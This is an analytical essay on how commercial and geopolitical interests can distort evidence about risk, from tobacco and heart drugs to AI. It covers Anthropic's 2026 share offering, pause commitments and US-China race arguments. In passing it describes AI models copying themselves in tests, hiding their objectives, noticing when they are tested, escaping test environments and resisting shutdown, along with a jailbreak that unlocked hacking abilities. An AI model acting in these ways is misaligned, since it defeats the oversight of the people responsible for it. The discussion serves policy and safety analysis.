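A propagandist with money can also run experiments and publish only the unfavourable results. This works best when each study is as small as possible. A thousand single trials of B would produce about 400 failures, and if the propagandist published only those, B would appear never to have worked. More independent scientists do help against this tactic, since the propagandist no longer depends on their mistakes. Weatherall and colleagues think that passing on other people's results is often the better choice, because it is cheap and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry research.

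Even someone with no wish to mislead can slow agreement. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one result for each side in every round, much as the US Fairness Doctrine encouraged broadcasters to do from 1949 to 1987. The policymakers still move towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist picks two results at random.

Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot prove that this happened with tobacco, but they combine it with the historical evidence to argue that selective sharing was probably an important cause of the delay. Their averages leave out the runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer, at most 10% of the total.

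### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also change what scientists believe, again without corrupting any of them. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its main example from heart medicine. Around 1980, many cardiologists thought that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea, but he warned that the drugs could be dangerous. His group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead checked whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks rather than years and cost far less.

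Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. Those researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the default even among scientists without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

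Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. They note that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with the industry, so its money had not changed his opinion. But when Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Sponsors that choose researchers for their views therefore also give them a reason to keep those views.

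To rule out hidden corruption, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose beliefs funding could not directly change. The researchers compare a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, and some of their methods favor the drug. A sponsor pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods favor the drug by more than a few percentage points. Those experiments influence colleagues, and newcomers to the field tend to copy the methods of its most productive members. Even modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to reach the right answer, but it had no such effect when everyone used the same method.

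Independent funding can make this worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, it gave more money to those the sponsor had already made productive. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants.

Limiting the choice of methods is another defence. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market restrain industry in this way. But the protection depends on who chooses the method. Manufacturers organised the conference on how US regulators should evaluate the heart drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it.

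The choice of method also affects findings in technology research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the standards of proof in studies involving Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. A later study, run jointly with academics, found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less often. That result was not significant under the stricter test the study used, but it would have been under the lenient threshold. The contrast shows that whether a result counts as significant can depend on a choice most readers never notice. It does not show that anyone chose a threshold to protect Meta, because the stricter test is good practice when a study measures many outcomes at once, and the studies were 14 years apart.

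### Seepage

Public attacks may also lead scientists to understate their own findings. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Seepage* (2015) that climate scientists had absorbed some of the language and assumptions of people who deny global warming, even while rebutting them. A summary on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World gives three psychological reasons. Scientists whom critics call alarmist may play down a threat to escape the label. When a minority view gets a lot of publicity, scientists in the majority may wrongly think few colleagues agree with them, and so keep quiet. People also tend to underestimate how much persuasive messages affect them.

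The main example in *Seepage* is the supposed "pause" in global warming. Temperatures rose more slowly than average for about a decade after 1998, and opponents of climate policy claimed that warming had stopped. Scientists published more than 200 papers on the slowdown, and some of these treated it as a challenge to mainstream climate science. Scientists had made no comparable effort to study earlier periods of unusually fast warming.

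This is weak evidence that the attacks changed the science. Scientists may study a slowdown because it puzzles them or because the public is asking about it, and according to the blog summary, the papers still reached sound conclusions and improved knowledge of how temperatures vary. Climate scientists reacted to the argument in different ways. *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, a post on the same blog, quotes Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University saying that the argument struck a chord with him, and replies to a long critique by Richard Betts of the UK Met Office.

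In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) concede that the earlier evidence was circumstantial, but they cite more direct evidence from interviews with scientists who had received freedom-of-information demands for their emails. All the scientists had changed how they communicated, and many censored themselves.

They also built a simulation using real temperature records from 1950 to 2017. A thousand simulated researchers started with a 1% belief in climate change, calculated the recent trend each year and shared their estimates. Without contrarians, they became virtually certain of warming by about 2000. Contrarians looked at only the last three years and discounted any warming they found. When they made up 3% of the community, roughly their real share among climate scientists, they had almost no effect. When they were more numerous, or took up more than their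 share of the discussion, they delayed the consensus but never prevented it.

The simulated scientists agree more slowly because they treat the contrarians' three-year trends as ordinary data. This makes the delay plausible, but the simulation doesn't model the fear of being called alarmist, so the interviews are better evidence that scientists hold back under attack.

### Why uncertainty and interest multiply

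In the sharing model, honest uncertainty and commercial interest work together to produce a dispute, though people often treat them as rival explanations. The number of misleading studies that the propagandist sends a policymaker is the total number of studies, times the chance that a study points the wrong way, times the share of those misleading studies that the propagandist passes on. Uncertainty determines the chance and interest determines the share, so the propagandist has no effect if either is zero.

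The table shows this for the policymaker in the example, who starts at 25% and hears from two of the twenty scientists. In the second row, both scientists report 60 successes in 100, and the propagandist has found one study with 48 successes.

| Her belief that B is better | No propagandist | With a propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of 10 trials | 63% | 13% |
| Studies of 100 trials | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

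With small studies and a propagandist, she ends up 87 percentage points short of certainty. Removing the propagandist would close 50 points of that gap. Keeping the propagandist but making the studies large would close nearly all of it. Because these effects add up to much more than 87 points, nobody can divide her doubt into one share due to interest and another due to uncertainty. But if nobody had a stake in the answer, 37 points of doubt would remain, and that doubt would shrink as more studies came in.

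Her doubt is also sincere. Interests may therefore have influenced a legislator's opinion even if he is honest, and a question may still have been open when a well-funded campaign began to dispute the evidence.

Multiplication is only an approximation, because an interested party can also add to the uncertainty. The makers of leaded gasoline did this when they controlled most of the research on lead, as does any company that withholds its data.

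### How far the models apply to AI

In the model of Weatherall and colleagues, researchers can repeat a trial as often as their resources allow, and everyone agrees on whether it succeeded. Evidence about catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, comes from a small number of indirect tests that soon go out of date. In the imagined test from earlier, a model tried to copy itself in a third of the trials. If the developer ran that test 10,000 times, nobody would doubt the one-third figure, but the objection that the scenario was artificial would still stand. Repeating one scenario doesn't increase the number of different scenarios and models researchers have tried, which is what matters. The advice to run larger studies is therefore much less useful for AI.

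Evidence also accumulates more slowly when its subject keeps changing. B's success rate stays the same in every round, so old results remain relevant. A critic can dismiss last year's AI test because it examined last year's model, and may be right. Researchers also may not converge on the truth about AI risk, although the scientists did in every run that Weatherall and colleagues counted. Experts are divided about AI, so the description of a settled scientific consensus that fails to reach policymakers fits tobacco after 1964 better than it fits AI.

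Industrial selection applies more directly, because it begins with honest disagreement about methods. Suppose some researchers judge a model's safety by asking it what it would do, others stage situations that reward misbehaviour, and asking finds fewer problems. A developer could bias the whole field towards finding fewer problems by funding only the researchers who ask, even if they all sincerely prefer that method. A trial that counted deaths exposed the heart-drug error, but nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes, so a similar bias in AI research could last longer.

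Selectively citing reassuring evidence works less well against claims about what is possible. If an AI system has broken out of a test environment once, fifty uneventful tests do not show that it cannot. They only help estimate how often it would. A single alarming incident is also poor evidence of frequency.

Selective sharing can mislead in either direction. Some tests will make even a safe system look dangerous, and a campaigner who publicises only those tests will mislead people just as the propagandist does. Seepage could also work in reverse, if researchers' colleagues would think them complacent for reporting good news.

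The percentages in the example don't apply to AI, but the problem of missing studies does. A developer could test a model in fifty scenarios and publish only the ten it passed. Medicine responded to misleading reports of research by setting up public registries of clinical trials. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that journals do not usually require registration for technology research, and that a company could look at its results privately before registering a study. A useful registry for AI would have to list every scenario that developers and critics tried, including the unpublished ones.

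## What investors and developers stand to lose

A company's temptation to bury or dispute a bad test result depends partly on how much the result would cost it. Outsiders got their clearest view yet of that cost in October 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts so that it could sell shares to the public. People who had left OpenAI over safety concerns founded Anthropic in 2021, so it should be more willing than most companies to admit danger, but it also has an enormous amount of money at stake.

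### Fixed bills and uncertain income

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In the third quarter alone it took in $17 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

This income could shrink quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of the first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

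Anthropic's own commitments are much harder to escape. It has to reserve chips and data centres years before it knows how much customers will buy. By November it had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That included $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September and $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. Other published totals are lower because they come from earlier documents or count different contracts. Anthropic could avoid some of this spending. Reuters estimated in September that the company could not cancel, or would have to pay regardless of use, about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

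Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that if he ordered enough computing capacity for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". He has also said that he plans for a scenario near the bottom tenth of the range he thinks possible, to leave a margin for weak demand.

New models bring in new business, so Anthropic needs a steady supply of them to pay for its computing capacity. If a safety test delays a model, customers may buy less or switch to a rival, but Anthropic's computing bills stay much the same.

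### The cost of a one-month delay

Suppose Anthropic finds something worrying in the final tests of a new model and delays its release for a month to investigate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, or about $5.7 billion a month. Customers could keep using the older models, so it would lose that much only if it suspended every product. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay would cost about $570 million.

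The loss is greater if the delay also pushes back every later model. Suppose monthly revenue would otherwise have doubled over the next year, from $5.7 billion to $11.3 billion. A company running a month late earns each month what it would have earned the month before. Over the year, it falls short by the difference between the last month's planned revenue and today's monthly revenue, again about $5.7 billion.

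Anthropic would meanwhile owe about $5.9 billion a month, if the $70.7 billion fell due evenly over the year. It would owe that money with or without the delay, so the bill isn't a further loss on top of the lost revenue. But it does mean Anthropic would save little by selling less.

These sums leave out customers who switch to a rival during the month and never come back. They also leave out extra sales of the old models, which could offset some of the loss. Anthropic reports that customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so it could serve them with capacity meant for the new model. The sums also exclude the harm from any accident that the extra month might prevent.

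Anthropic could afford such a delay, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But a fall in the share price might cost its shareholders far more than the delay would cost the company in sales. Its outstanding shares were worth about $1.27 trillion at the close of their first day of trading. A 1% fall would have cost shareholders $12.7 billion, more than two months of the company's revenue.

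### The share offering

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator (Anthropic, 2026). A company must file this document before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks when it listed in June. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, more than four times as many as Meta's had.

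In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company considered this most likely if people misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. It also acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern.

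Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they were aligned "may decline as a result". In a draft that Reuters saw in September, it also conceded that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits what the tests can show. It therefore warned investors not to put too much trust in reassuring results.

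Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI risk, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Despite the warnings, Anthropic's share sale was a record, raising $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each, above the proposed price range. Trading began on 19 November. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, including shares that employees and others had yet to receive. Anthropic raised a further $26 billion by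 selling shares privately to large companies, including Nvidia, Google and the chipmaker AMD.

### Why warn investors about extinction?

US law gives companies a strong reason to list every danger they can think of. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if a registration statement left out an important fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Leaving out a warning could therefore cost a company far more than including an unnecessary one. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

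The S-1 is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe than its wording suggests. A commentary on the website The State of AI argues nearly the opposite, that talk of existential risk had unusually few consequences for Anthropic until its officers and directors had to sign a statement for the SEC. Signing does make people careful, but here the careful choice was to include the warning. Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity is better evidence, because he didn't need to give a number to satisfy securities lawyers.

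A general warning also commits the company to very little. An investor who reads that AI systems could resist shutdown does not learn whether the model now on sale did so in last month's tests. Anthropic can satisfy its lawyers with the general warning and still have a commercial reason to keep quiet about the test results.

### What investors' demand shows

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic had to sell, so the warnings did not deter them. The warnings may still have lowered the share price, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. Anthropic had also talked about these dangers for years, so investors had already had time to take them into account. Some may also have valued the company less because of its promises. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the sale that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against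 the public good could lower its valuation.

The price of Anthropic shares also doesn't measure how likely investors think extinction is. If AI killed everyone, people who had bought government bonds would lose as much as people who had bought Anthropic shares. An investor can't avoid that loss by not buying the shares, so it hardly affects the decision. Similarly, in the model of an AI race, the shared disaster doesn't affect the choice between leading and following.

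Share prices reacted to the prospect of slower development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow its most advanced work. Over the next two trading days, the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, lost more than $600 billion in value. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, traders feared that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Prices recovered after Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stressed that their companies would not cut investment, and excitement about a new assistant from Meta also helped.

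Two days of share prices are weak evidence, because markets move for many reasons. Still, investors sold at the suggestion of a slowdown, then lined up to buy from a company that had warned them about human extinction. Both reactions make sense if investors object to an admission of danger only when it threatens spending. In that case, a developer with a worrying test result would risk little by saying that AI is dangerous in general, but would have much more to fear from a finding that forced it to stop.

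### How money could affect safety decisions

The share sale made thousands of Anthropic's employees millionaires. Many can't sell immediately, because the company will release locked-up shares in stages around its first earnings reports. An employee who finds a serious fault shortly before one of those dates has a personal reason to hope it is a false alarm. The imagined researcher who searched an unwelcome test for flaws was in the same position, and he sincerely believed what he found.

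Each of Anthropic's seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. They have promised to give 80% of their stakes to charity. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a high share price, but they may care about the price just as much. A founder who expects the donation to save lives could feel more justified in protecting its value.

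Anthropic's outside shareholders have less power over these decisions than shareholders at most companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz points out that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors who disliked a delay could sell their shares, but they couldn't easily replace the people who ordered it. This protects the founders from shareholder pressure, but they still have their own financial interest in the decision.

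The pace of releases adds to the pressure. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It released one new model ten days after Amodei's essay and another six days after that. It also admitted that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. With releases this close together, a safety team that asks for another month may delay two models.

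Safety research also competes with other work for computing power. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. In the S-1, it described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but did not say how much it spends on it in total. The 6% figure is hard to interpret because it covers one week, the company decided what counted as safety, and some valuable safety research needs many people but few chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing on training, research and its own internal work in the first half of the year. If 6% of that went to safety, the total would be roughly $360 million, or 2% of revenue.

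### The abandoned promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as taking a similar position, in which Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

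Anthropic was opposing a pause on its own, not disputing the evidence of danger, and it may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But the change affects how the company handles evidence. Under a firm pledge, a sufficiently bad test result would stop work automatically. Without one, someone has to decide whether the result is bad enough, knowing what a rival is about to release and what a delay would do to the share price. A promise that depends on what rivals do is also weakest when the race is closest, which is when a developer is most tempted to release too soon.

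Some safety advocates think Anthropic has gone back on its word. In the week of the listing, an open letter urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Hindustan Times reported that Amodei responded to such doubts on the day trading began, saying Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and would not give in to business or political pressure. He did not say what result would make him stop. Developers do sometimes accept the commercial cost of holding back. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and withheld one from release.

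### Suppliers with no promise to break

Anthropic's suppliers have as much reason as Anthropic to want development to continue, and several have invested in the company. Amazon has put in about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. Both companies, along with Microsoft, also resell Claude and build or sell competing models. Anthropic warned investors that such relationships could create conflicts of interest.

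Other companies also have a financial stake in this expansion. The chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed most of a $35 billion debt that pays for chips Anthropic will rent, and it announced another deal worth $63 billion on the day of Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX's AI business competes with Anthropic but would lose this income if Anthropic stopped buying.

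Chipmakers would lose much more from some safety measures than from others. If Anthropic held back a finished model for a month, Nvidia would lose little, because Anthropic would still want the chips. A limit on training would hurt Nvidia far more, because at least two-thirds of the computing Anthropic paid for in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers. That may be why Amodei and Altman could calm the market by promising to keep investing.

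Critics can compare a developer's conduct with its published safety policy and complain when the policy gets weaker. A company that only sells chips or lends money does not decide whether a model is safe to release, and it can oppose a limit on training without breaking a safety promise. In November 2026 Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion, roughly twice as much as Anthropic, and much of that value depended on AI developers continuing to buy its chips.

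## Competition with China as a reason to discount evidence

A chipmaker or AI developer can oppose a slowdown by saying that China would overtake the United States, without mentioning its own revenue. Companies make this argument in election campaigns and when opposing state laws. Governments have their own reasons to accept it, since they want powerful AI for their armed forces, intelligence agencies and economies.

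### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does.
2. If American developers slow down, China will take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of continuing.
4. Evidence of danger should therefore not slow American developers.

The argument is strongest when the person making it admits that AI is dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI have narrowed the gap with the top American models, and China's government has rejected any slowdown. If American companies stopped, developers whom American regulators cannot inspect might build equally dangerous systems a little later. The United States would then have less influence over international rules and weaker defences against AI-assisted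 attacks. With a comfortable lead, it could spend some time on safety without falling behind.

China's progress, however, depends partly on American choices. Chinese developers buy American chips when they can, and they can train their models on the outputs of American models, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. American officials have also not always treated Chinese progress as an overriding threat. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers.

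The United States could pause briefly without losing its lead. If American developers were eight months ahead, a one-month pause would leave them seven months ahead. But nobody knows the true gap, and several pauses could eliminate it.

The harm from a Chinese lead in AI would depend on whether China could control the systems it built. If it could, it might gain a lasting military advantage or spread its methods of surveillance. But a country that finishes first without being able to control its AI does not get the power it raced for. President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" depends on the winner staying in control, which people worried about misalignment doubt. Unlike extinction, a foreign lead might also be reversible.

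Even if all three premises are true, they are reasons to continue despite the danger, not evidence that the danger is small. They are also compatible with measures that hardly slow anyone down, such as reporting incidents or negotiating with China.

### How a rival changes the threshold

Suppose a pause would remove the danger completely. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without a pause, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of delay and R the cost of a rival's gain. Continuing has an expected loss of p × L, and pausing costs C + R. A pause is therefore worthwhile when

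p > (C + R) / L

Let L be 100 and C be 2. Without a rival, R is zero and a pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. If a rival's gain makes R equal to 8, the threshold rises to 10%. A 5% risk then justifies a pause when there is no rival but not when there is one, even though the evidence for that risk is the same in both cases.

R combines the second and third premises by multiplying the chance that the United States would lose its lead by pausing by the harm a Chinese lead would do. A 10% chance of a harm of 80 gives the figure of 8. Someone who was certain that a pause would lose the lead would put R at 80, and would not pause unless the risk of catastrophe was above 82%. Two people who agree about every safety test can therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because they put R at different values.

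Estimates of R depend on guesses about another country's secret programmes and future conduct, so they are no more certain than estimates of p. An official who demands proof of catastrophe but assumes a rival's victory makes the kind of lopsided comparison that Nriagu found in Kehoe's defence of leaded gasoline.

The formula also assumes that an American pause removes the danger, but a Chinese system may carry the same danger. Let q be the probability of catastrophe if the United States pauses and China continues. Pausing alone is then worthwhile only when

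p − q > (C + R) / L

The table applies this to a 5% risk.

| Situation | Expected loss avoided | Cost to the United States | Worth pausing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| China continues and its system is safe | 5 | 10 | No |
| China continues and its system carries a 3% risk | 2 | 10 | No |
| Both countries pause | 5 | 2 | Yes |

If China would be at least as careless as the United States, q is as large as p, and no evidence of danger, however strong, can justify pausing alone. The race model described earlier, in which a shared disaster cancels out, leads to the same conclusion. But q falls if American restraint leads Chinese developers to take more care, and it rises if competition makes both sides less careful.

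When both countries pause, neither gains on the other, so R disappears. A risk too small to justify pausing alone can therefore justify an agreement. If China secretly broke the agreement, the United States would bear the loss of 8 and still face the full 5% risk. The agreement is worthwhile if the chance of such cheating is below about 23%, which makes inspections valuable. But if officials had persuaded themselves that the risk was only 2%, they would see no net gain even in an agreement that China was certain to keep. Playing down the danger therefore weakens the case for joint action as well as the case for pausing alone.

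### What American officials have said

An official who thinks R is large can accept evidence of danger and still refuse to pause. Defending this position in public means telling voters that the government has chosen to run the risk, and it is easier to say that there is hardly any risk. The race becomes a reason to dispute evidence when officials argue for a lower p because R is large. That argument is invalid because how close the race with China is does not affect whether an American model will obey its operators.

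Vice President JD Vance mostly avoided the question of evidence when he spoke at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that such conferences were often "too risk-averse" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He did describe one danger as established, saying that hostile foreign governments had used AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records his promise to block them.

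On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests AI models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used "the guise of national security" to justify censorship and regulation. The renamed body would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

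The word "demonstrable" sets a standard of evidence. A testing body that looks only for dangers already demonstrated may miss new ones. But the change may have affected the government's message more than its testing. FedScoop noted at the time that the body's main role looked much the same, and CAISI went on to work with developers to evaluate their frontier models.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025). In his opening statement, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan still proposed research into understanding and controlling AI systems, so the administration put rivalry first without denying the danger. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption,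 Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That position made it harder to negotiate a joint pause, which would let both countries reduce the risk while giving up the least.

Trump disputed the danger itself in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, in the essay that unsettled the stock market, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. When reporters in Ireland asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he said he wanted to stay ahead of China and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump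 Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. The same day, speaking by phone to a conference where Nvidia's Jensen Huang was on stage, he called the fears "a hoax".

These statements come closest to arguing that p is low because R is large. Trump made the two claims together and gave no technical reason to doubt the danger. He may still sincerely find the idea of a robot takeover absurd, whatever China does. The attack on Hugging Face had already happened, so he could not rebut it with a forecast.

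David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the developers' motives, saying that Amodei's call looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. But he also said that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down voluntarily. Some Republicans wanted the government to act. Senator Ted Cruz discussed legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*.

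### The White House Accord

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a document about preventing it. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined him on 29 September in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official name for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
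- Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them.
- Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any faults.

The White House AI accord commits its signatories to look for misalignment, but none of the commitments quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) requires a company to publish what its auditors find. A company could discover that a model had tried to deceive its engineers, correct the fault and tell nobody outside. The signatories also named no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

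Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

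### When Washington acted on evidence of danger

In June 2026 the US government claimed that an Anthropic model was dangerous, and Anthropic disputed the evidence. On 12 June officials ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

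The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the hacking abilities of Mythos. The partner was Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also builds competing models.

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that the government's standard would essentially stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in disputing the government's claim, but the lack of written evidence made that claim hard to assess.

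The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. He also said the two weeks of work with the company would strengthen American leadership in AI. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. Officials who opposed a slowdown were therefore willing to delay particular models by restricting access to them, but they did not halt research.

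Rivalry with China can explain both the delays and the resistance to a slowdown. Chinese hackers could use a model with broken safeguards, so restricting it fits the aim of staying ahead of China. A model that escapes its developer's control may not help any foreign government, so competition gives officials less reason to look for that danger. In his June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump similarly refused to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation but accepted that advanced AI raised new national security considerations.

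After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government accepted a limit on development. But the channel suggests that both think a serious incident is possible, and it could give each some evidence about how the other handles failures.

### China's government has similar incentives

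Chinese officials and state media also answered Amodei's warning by asking who would benefit from a slowdown. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that state media called his proposal an American strategy of containment. The state-backed *Global Times* described it as "Cold War" thinking, and the Foreign Ministry rejected attempts to curb China's technological development.

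Chinese state media said that a slowdown would hold China back. They had a reasonable complaint about its terms, because Amodei wanted to keep American restrictions on China's access to advanced AI technology, but their answer did not address whether the systems were dangerous. Trump, meanwhile, said that resistance to AI pleased only China. If both countries slowed down, they could not both end up at a disadvantage to each other.

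China's government has acknowledged the danger in other settings. It and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. A safety framework issued in China in 2024 included the risk that AI might seek power and escape human control. The government updated the framework on 14 September 2026. The Straits Times links the update to fears that people could use AI against China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure, and says the safeguards are not meant to restrain Chinese AI companies.

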